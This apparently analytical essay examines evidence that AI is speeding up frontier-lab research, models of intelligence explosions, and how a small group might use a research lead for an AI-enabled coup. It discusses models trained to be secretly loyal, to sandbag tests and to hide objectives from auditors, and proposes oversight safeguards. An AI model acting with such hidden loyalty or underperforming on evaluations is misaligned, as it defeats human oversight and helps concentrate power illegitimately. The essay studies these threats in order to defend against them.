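The best public evidence of how much AI speeds up a frontier lab is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

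They saw internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as test scores for unreleased models. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks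 than others do. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. That would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was then benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning. People were still in charge of the research in October 2026. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

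Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that they cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These sound more like measurements than methods, but a rival could still use them to decide which research to use its chips for, much as OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that reinforcement learning was worth trying. Anthropic may also have been discreet because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

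Outsiders could also have missed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. Insiders therefore knew both how good their best model was and how quickly the next ones were improving.

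But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. If every frontier lab had doubled its pace, none would have gained on the others, and old secrets would lose their value sooner. At twice the pace that Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival would close a tenfold gap in about eight months instead of 1.3 years.

### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of their code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

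Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much research as a whole would gain from eight times as much code (Kwa 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a gain of the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. The figure is lower if AI writes wordier code or people use it to write things they hardly need. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, Kwa's more detailed model gives between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5x, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

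METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much a newer model speeds up research. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave some of them Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and others Claude Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This was a small pilot with a single task, on which a program can easily measure success. But if an insider's private model is four months ahead of anything rivals can use, 1.8x is a reasonable first guess at how much faster the insider's researchers can do this sort of work.

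Overall progress speeds up by less than the researchers do, because they still have to wait for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Training compute was not growing any faster, so doubling the overall pace means methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the increase in labour today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

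Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Tenfold is also far above Kwa's July estimate. Models improved in the meantime, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something besides labour was helping.

### A private model and a tenth of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a formula for this in the spring, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

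pace of progress in methods = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means how many times faster the staff would have to work, without AI, to get as much done. If labour and chips both double, methods improve twice as fast, because the exponents add up to 1. If AI quadruples labour and the chips stay the same, methods improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to methods and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Labour would have to rise 5.3-fold to double the pace of overall progress.

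With the formula, we can put a price on a shortage of chips. Suppose a group has a secret model that quadruples its research labour, but only a tenth of its rival's experiment compute. The rival has no such model. Setting the rival's labour, compute and pace at 1 each, the group's pace is

4^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 2.14 × 0.355 ≈ 0.76

So the group falls further behind every month, even though its researchers get four times as much done. It would need 6.6 times the rival's labour to keep up. If the rival obtained the same research model, through a leak or by training one itself, the group's pace would fall to 35% of the rival's.

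A tenfold shortage of compute is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and lists difficulty running experiments among the handicaps of having fewer chips.

The group also needs chips to run its research model. If each researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, for example, 250 working days would cost $600,000 per researcher.

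Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. The group would move at 1.3 times the rival's pace under the first pair and 0.3 times the rival's pace under the second.

The formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution, meaning how well extra labour can make up for missing experiments. Kwa illustrates the extremes with shoes and spreads. A left shoe is useless without a right one, while margarine can replace butter. A more general formula has a setting for this, the elasticity of substitution σ:

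pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. The table gives the pace of a group with a tenth of its rival's compute, with the rival's pace again set to 1. The last column uses Cotra's tenfold estimate for labour.

| Substitution between labour and compute | Pace with 4x labour | Pace with 10x labour |
|---|---|---|
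| None (σ = 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weak (σ = 0.5) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Fairly weak (σ = 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| Strong (σ = 2) | 1.54 | 3.54 |

If AI researchers are a poor substitute for compute, the better research model hardly matters. At σ = 0.5, the group would reach only 22% of the rival's pace even with an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for results. If they are a good substitute, the group overtakes a rival with ten times its chips. AI researchers might make up for the missing compute by choosing their experiments better, or by working out from theory which ones they can skip.

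The formulas give the pace at one moment and leave out diminishing returns. A group that pulls ahead has to find increasingly hard ideas, while a follower still has easier ones left to find.

### More AI or more experiments?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute Anthropic uses for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

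In Greenblatt's formula, the value of one more chip to the researchers is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If AI quadruples labour, an extra chip is worth 2.1 times as much as before, and it remains worth more than before until the researchers have four times as many chips. A lab that can buy chips at a steady price should therefore increase its experiment compute by the same factor as its labour. On a log scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the faster progress and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure of 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

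The weakest assumption is the steady price. Anthropic must compete for new chips or take them from training and paying customers, so the more it wants, the more each one is likely to cost. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's answer that AI gets as much as 80% of the credit only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. The formula confirms this. That is a very steep rise for a company that can rent from several suppliers, though perhaps not during a few months when none of them has spare capacity.

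Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For this to bring AI's share to 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment, and Tadepalli thinks frontier labs watch their compute much too closely for that. A higher exponent for labour would also help METR's case, since an exponent of 0.9 would raise AI's share from 44% to 72%. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which makes such a high exponent hard to defend.

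A better objection is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Josh You's figures show Anthropic's total spending on compute growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, but they don't show that this growth has sped up. Davidson assumes that compute growth has not accelerated. If so, the research teams could have got more than their usual increase only by taking a larger share of the total.

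Anthropic has published some of the information needed to settle this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people can oversee its agents. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. According to the stock-market filing that Downing analysed, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research and training in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of that, as Denain and Wu estimated for other companies, roughly $4.5 billion to $5.3 billion went to experiments and other development work.

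But a single snapshot can't show whether the research share rose during the year, and Tadepalli's argument depends on that rise. No outsider has checked how research compute is split between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to look into that, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

METR and Tadepalli may partly disagree about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more research chips only because AI had made them more useful, METR could reasonably credit the whole effect to AI. For an insider, though, it matters whether the speedup depends on having more chips. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive. If the lab also gives them 2.5 times the experiment compute, overall progress doubles by Greenblatt's reckoning (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). A group with the same model but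 no extra chips would progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would slow the labs down, and a group short of chips would face such a limit even without a law.

### Whether a few months' lead would grow

In these calculations, AI helps human researchers. If AI could do all of the research itself, each software improvement would make it a better researcher, and it could then make the next improvement sooner. A loop like this that speeds up without new chips is called a software-only intelligence explosion. The first lab to enter one could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

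In many economic models this depends on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1.2, doubling the research effort eventually doubles software efficiency 1.2 times. When AI does the research, more efficient software also increases the research effort, so each round of improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1. If r is below 1, diminishing returns gradually slow progress.

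Estimates of r could be too high because some methods, like the Transformer, help more in bigger training runs, and labs have measured their progress in years when their runs were growing fast. During an explosion that lasts a few months, a lab would have roughly the same chips throughout, so new methods would give only the gains they provide without larger runs.

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is probably small. In his example of methods worth 3.3x at a lab's new scale and 2.5x at its old one, the true growth rate is about three-quarters of the measured one (log 2.5 / log 3.3). A measured r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which would change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. But Davidson suspects companies compare their methods every few months. Compute that triples in a year grows by only about a third in three months, so its growth would distort the comparison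 much less.

His conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure, and he asks them to publish the figures. Estimates of software progress, the other half of the calculation, are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of their assumptions could change them by nearly a factor of ten. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether r is above or below 1.

Even so, we can estimate what the answer would mean for a short lead. Take two labs with the same fixed stock of chips, and suppose that AI does all the research in both. One starts three months before the other. In a simple version of the model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency^(1 − 1/r). If the first doubling takes three months, the leader's advantage in efficiency develops like this:

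| Months since the leader started | Lead if r = 1.2 | Lead if r = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 12 | 2.9x | 1.8x |
| 18 | 5.2x | 1.7x |
| 24 | 41x | 1.6x |

For most of the first year, an explosion would make little difference to the size of the lead. The leads differ greatly only later, and by then the rival may have bought more chips. A faster start would make them diverge sooner. If the first doubling took one month and the head start were also one month, the 41-fold lead would arrive after eight months. Davidson's chart shows explosions taking off five to eight months after full automation.

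The table also includes a rival that learns every secret immediately but needs three months to put each one to use. It has to adapt its code, train a model and set that model to work on research, and by then the leader is three months further on. If r is 1.2, this delay would put the rival further and further behind, while at 0.91 the rival would stay close. At 1.2, a stream of new methods could therefore keep a lab ahead even if all of them leaked, as long as the rival could not shorten the delay.

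METR's findings have moved Davidson (2026) moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, he reasons that if Anthropic really doubled its pace by adding AI labour, compute shortages can't have been holding research back as tightly as some economists had predicted. Compute shortages could still do so later, which he always thought more likely. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

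Tadepalli's point weakens Davidson's inference. If Anthropic's experiment compute also grew faster than before, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what AI could do with a fixed number of chips. This matters most for a small group that had taken over a lab's research model but could not add to its hardware. The group would be relying on AI to speed up research without more chips, which nobody has yet observed, since every lab that has sped up its research with AI was buying chips as fast as it could.

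Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion. A three-month lag would then leave a rival as far behind in capability as a lag of six to nine months does at the old pace.

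## The AI-enabled coup scenario: what a small group would have to control

A lab normally uses a research lead to sell better products, but a few people at the top might use it to seize political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this danger in Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They were considering AI that doesn't exist yet and would be better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

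Anyone who stages a coup today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the country running. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make those people unnecessary. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader. Somebody at a lab could train models to be secretly loyal to that person, so that the models pass every test and later act on that person's behalf. Or a few people could outmanoeuvre everyone else because they alone have access to much stronger AI. Publishing a lab's training methods would mainly affect exclusive access, though it could also help outsiders detect a secret loyalty.

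### How access could narrow

Forethought expects the number of frontier labs to shrink. Development costs at the frontier were growing 2.5-fold a year when the report came out, and a government might merge the labs to keep AI away from terrorists and rival states. The first lab to automate its own research could also leave the others far behind.

Access could narrow inside each lab too. Labs already use new models internally for months before the public gets them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. As models become more dangerous, a lab has good reason to limit which employees may use them without safeguards, but a chief executive could demand an exception, as could a head of state citing national security. Once AI does the research, the lab no longer needs human researchers with access, so fewer people would be able to notice what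 the leaders were doing.

The leaders might also hide how capable their AI was. In April 2025, companies had no legal duty to publish what their internal models could do. A model secretly loyal to the leaders could do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it.

Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a lab four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead about as large as ChatGPT's over GPT-2.

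The forecast covers only software, the part of a lead that disclosure gives away. If the new methods leaked, a rival with similar chips could in principle recover all three years of progress. But it would need time to put the methods to use, and while the leader kept up that pace, each month of delay would put the rival nine months further behind, measured at the old rate of progress.

Forethought also lists reasons why rivals might catch up. As methods improved, groups with less money could often repeat a frontier result one to two years later. More than twenty groups had trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. DeepSeek-R1 suggested that a rival could come close with fairly little compute. Thieves might also steal weights, and rising profits might attract new companies. Forethought considers these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration.

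Rivals have since caught up faster than that. OpenAI, for example, passed Claude Mythos Preview at hacking within about five months. But people were still in charge of the research at these labs, so their record is weak evidence of how long a lead from full automation would last.

### Project Prometheus

One of Forethought's illustrative scenarios begins in 2030, when the US government puts frontier AI development and compute under a single authority, Project Prometheus. Its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so, at his AI adviser's suggestion, he has every new system made secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves, and when the president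 tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

Besides his secret, Reeves has the country's frontier AI compute, legal authority over the project and an army that relies on his systems. If somebody had published his algorithms in 2031, no American rival would have had enough chips to make full use of them. Publication might still have stopped him by showing investigators how he had hidden the systems' loyalty to him.

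In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI throughout the armed forces. He said the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on how to have loyal systems deployed. A group that didn't get them deployed would have to build its own weapons in automated factories, which depends on more speculative claims about what superintelligent AI could do.

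Davidson also compared companies with presidents. An AI company has exclusive access to its new models by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in a company to get the same access. But a president can openly ask for military AI that obeys the commander-in-chief, while a company has to hide any loyalty it builds in, even from tests that nobody has invented yet.

### Four positions

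How much a group could do depends partly on how many copies of its AI it can run. Forethought assumes that a chip like the H100 performs about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and cites estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 for the human brain. If future AI is as efficient as the brain, one chip can do the work of 0.008 to 80 people. The table applies this range to several groups. For the lab, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025.

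| What the group has | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe | none of its own | none until it trains a model |
| The recipe and the weights | 1,000, rented | 8 to 80,000 |
| 1% of a lab's compute | 17,400 | 140 to 1.4 million |
| All of a lab's compute | 1.74 million | 14,000 to 140 million |

The ranges are very wide, but the uncertainty is the same in every row, so the ratios between rows are more reliable than the individual numbers.

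**A person who leaves with the recipe** still has no trained model. Training one with 10^26 operations costs about $120 million at $2 per chip-hour, and would take nearly seven years on 1,000 H100s. The person therefore needs a backer with tens of thousands of chips, and has to tell the backer's engineers the secret. Applying only the post-training part of the recipe to a downloaded model would cost less. DeepSeek post-trained its own base model for under $300,000. But the recipe may depend on data and practice tasks that the person couldn't take. If the recipe became public, the person would lose their advantage over any rival with as many chips once that rival had put it to use, which might take a well-prepared lab weeks or months.

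**A person who also has the weights** can skip the training. Renting 1,000 H100s costs about $48,000 a day, which a rich individual could afford. Publishing the recipe wouldn't end this advantage immediately, because rivals would still have to train their own model. With the recipe and enough chips, they could probably do that within a few months, since OpenAI took that long to pass Mythos Preview without the recipe.

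But the lab still has its own copy of the weights and, in this example, 1,740 times as many chips, and it will soon have a better model. The thief has an advantage only over outsiders. That could be enough for a single project, since Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost only about $100,000. Any software flaws the model found would stay useful until somebody fixed them, even if the recipe became public. However, 1,000 chips may not be enough to replace a country's civil servants, and the company renting out the chips could switch them off.

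**An executive who can divert part of a lab's compute** would get each new model and method as the lab produced it, without having to steal anything. Renting 1% of the chips in this example would cost about $300 million a year. Extra chips would also make the same model stronger, as o1's exam scores showed.

If the recipe became public, the lab's lead over other labs, and the executive's with it, would shrink over the following months, whereas colleagues who learned of the diversion could end it in an afternoon. The group would also struggle to work outside the lab. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress, a team with the lab's research model but only 1% of its experiment compute would progress at about an eighth of the lab's pace (0.01^0.45 ≈ 0.13). To keep receiving the lab's discoveries, the group would have to stay inside the lab undetected.

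**A group that directs all of a lab's compute and can hold rivals back** is the only one of these groups that resembles Project Prometheus. It would lose little if its training recipe became public, because nobody else would have enough chips to use the recipe fully. Its lead could last until others built or regained enough compute, and Forethought thinks government centralisation could give a project a lead of many years.

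Even the largest lab has only a small share of the world's AI compute, so to hold rivals back, a group that controlled one lab would also have to keep them from using the rest. That would probably require a government's power over cloud companies and exports. Forethought also mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their training runs. If the lab rents its chips, the group would also need the owners to cooperate, or a way to force them to.

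The group's need for outside help also depends on what drives further AI progress. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that an explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also needed better chips and more factories would spread power across many countries and industries.

### Could a brief lead be enough?

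If rivals need three months to catch up, they will be too late to help stop a coup that happens in two. Coups can be very quick, and some have needed few people. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and one in Ghana in 1981 that took only ten soldiers.

A small group can succeed in a coup because most soldiers want to be on the winning side. Davidson made this point on the AXRP podcast, citing Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes how plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the new rulers go along. Someone with a few weeks' lead in hacking might be able to create the same impression by breaking into military communications.

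Preparing for a coup usually takes much longer than carrying it out. Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI, and three of them work only if the armed forces have already deployed it widely. The fourth is to build a private robot army in secret, which would take factories as well as clever designs. Executives with a three-month lead but no soldiers would struggle to do any of this today, while a president whose generals were already wavering might need only a little help. A brief lead is therefore much more dangerous when the group that has it already has some hold over the state.

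A group could also use a brief lead to gain a longer-lasting advantage. It could plant a secret loyalty in a model that the armed forces keep using after rivals have caught up. The rivals' progress would still help, because auditors with equally good AI would be more likely to find the loyalty. Davidson points out that if the weights are still in storage, somebody might discover it five years later with a new test. A lead would be harder to undo if the group had used it to take over the chip supply or shut down its competitors.

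### What if nobody knows?

If a lab keeps a capability secret, its rivals don't know to try to match it and don't get the hints an announcement would give. But competing labs tend to work on the same things anyway, as the separate cryptography findings at Anthropic and OpenAI showed.

Secrecy does more to keep the people who could stop a coup from preparing than to keep rivals from catching up. A board, a parliament or an army won't take precautions against AI it doesn't know about, even if another company has an equally good model. Rivals might catch up without realising they had anything to defend against.

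Keeping such a secret would be hard while many people still worked at the lab. Employees can see which jobs are using the chips, data centre owners can see how much power they draw, and investors may ask why the company isn't selling its best model. Automation would remove many of the employees who could notice. Outsiders can also learn how good a lab's unreleased models are, as METR did during eleven weeks at Anthropic, but METR could do this only because Anthropic let it in.

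### Sharing access, reporting models and watching the chips

Forethought recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties, more or less widely depending on how dangerous the capabilities are. AI help with strategy should generally be available to many people, including opposing political parties. Only those securing important systems should get AI with advanced hacking skills at first. Several government bodies should oversee military research. Employees and auditors should have access to the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can use it to hide a loyalty from them.

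Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed the advice on hacking fairly closely, although Anthropic chose most of the recipients. Sharing access doesn't make the recipients equal to the lab. An auditor with enough credit to run a few hundred copies can check what a model can do, but can't keep up with a million copies working for the chief executive. To correct this, the lab would have to share inference compute as well.

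To deal with hidden capabilities, Forethought wants labs to report what their internal models can do, even models they never release. The reports should go to a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. Labs should also publish redacted versions where they can, protect whistleblowers, and set up their AI to alert outsiders if someone asks it to help with a coup.

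A model with a secret loyalty might cheat on the tests that a report relies on. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams that could inspect the training data succeeded. Auditors therefore need to see how the lab made the model, which is the information labs guard most closely. Disclosing that information to a few auditors could expose a plot without revealing the lab's methods to every competitor.

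Forethought also asks labs to disclose who is using their AI, for what, and with how much compute. This is the most direct protection against an executive who diverts chips, but the figures would have to be detailed and frequent. An annual breakdown rounded to whole percentages could miss the 17,400 chips in the example above. Outside monitors would need something closer to a continuous log of large jobs, and more than one person would have to approve each job before it started.

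A head of state or chief executive could abolish some of these protections. Forethought hopes that writing them into contracts and spreading authority among people who would resist will make this difficult. It also thinks that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent most attempts. These safeguards would work poorly if one project controlled all the frontier compute, and Forethought advises against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. However, a single project might have better security and less reason to rush.

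### Plan A: publish the methods and guard the chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a far more radical kind of openness. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal, in which each country can take its time because it knows the other isn't racing ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency", so that AI projects stop hoarding secrets.

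Labs would have to publish their algorithms, but weights would stay secret. The two governments would monitor the large clusters needed to use the algorithms. Someone who left a lab with its algorithms would have nothing to sell, and an executive who diverted chips or trained a hidden loyalty into a model would risk discovery by outside researchers. The plan would do less about stolen weights. It also relies on the two governments to prevent either one from turning its own clusters into a Project Prometheus.

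Critics worry that somebody will publish a training method efficient enough to work without a large cluster. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, warns that once powerful AI can be trained on consumer hardware, efforts to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. It calls for a ban on research into more efficient algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely.

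A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made the same objection and proposed sharing new methods only among researchers with security clearance, including Chinese officials in American labs. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if Washington and Beijing both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly run it. The clearance proposal would still let both governments learn new methods, and they are the two best able to hide a large project.

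Another commenter thought small developers were unlikely to reach superintelligence because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That estimate is close to the MIT team's figure, but it describes past methods and doesn't rule out a future method that works well on a few chips.

Anthropic's announcement that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations to train makes the worry more immediate. In the discussion that backslashN started, one reader concluded that covert projects must be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about 0.6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, would need for training runs of different sizes. The two larger figures are Vladimir Nesov's guesses.

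| Training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026, at most | 10^26 | 8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 years |
| Anthropic's next, larger model | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10 years |

A hidden cluster of this size could train a model to match most of the 2026 models in less than a year, if its owners also had the data, but it would be far too slow for the next generation. Better methods would shorten all these times. If the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, the two-year run would take four months if it started a year later. Plan A tries to slow such progress for this reason. The plan could still work despite the low figures, but inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than people thought, or the pause would have to begin before models became too dangerous.

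### If the agreement fails

Davidson raises a different problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Under Plan A, a joint authority decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, while compute keeps growing, by about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, a country could immediately run all the forbidden algorithms on all that compute.

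The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase would therefore speed it up about 25-fold (5 × 5), and a 10,000-fold increase about 600-fold. With those increases, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even if everyone knew the methods, whoever started first might still win before anyone else could react.

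To deter this, Plan A would place American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them. Davidson doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres, since it would lose its own in return. He leans towards limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. *Plan A*, a follow-up post about further research, accepts that a version that limits compute would be easier to enforce.

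Better software could still leak to covert projects, so Davidson suggests strongly favouring scale-dependent algorithms, which are of little use to anyone with few chips. Labs could also tailor their software to hardware that covert projects don't have. These measures would make publication safer against small groups without chips, because most of the benefit would stay with the owners of large clusters. They would not weaken a small group that controlled those clusters.

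### What publication would cost

Publishing a training recipe helps every developer who can afford to use it, including those who would leave out the safeguards. A $120 million training run is too expensive for most criminals but not for dozens of governments and large companies. Any of them could release the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and people who could not have trained the model could then run it.

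Publication would also take away much of the labs' commercial advantage and, as Davidson points out, help China catch up. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be in a stronger position than if the two countries had never made it. He considers a Chinese victory especially bad because it would probably leave a single dictator in control of the world. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of AI itself taking over by more than it would increase the danger of a Chinese victory.

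Access to a model is easier to control than knowledge of how to make one. A lab can let defenders use a model's hacking skills for two months, watch how they use them and cut off anyone who misuses them, but it can't take back a published algorithm. For preventing coups, this favours giving many independent people access to the strongest models and telling auditors how those models were trained. It also favours publishing a method only when the people who would become able to use it would be less dangerous than the few who already can.
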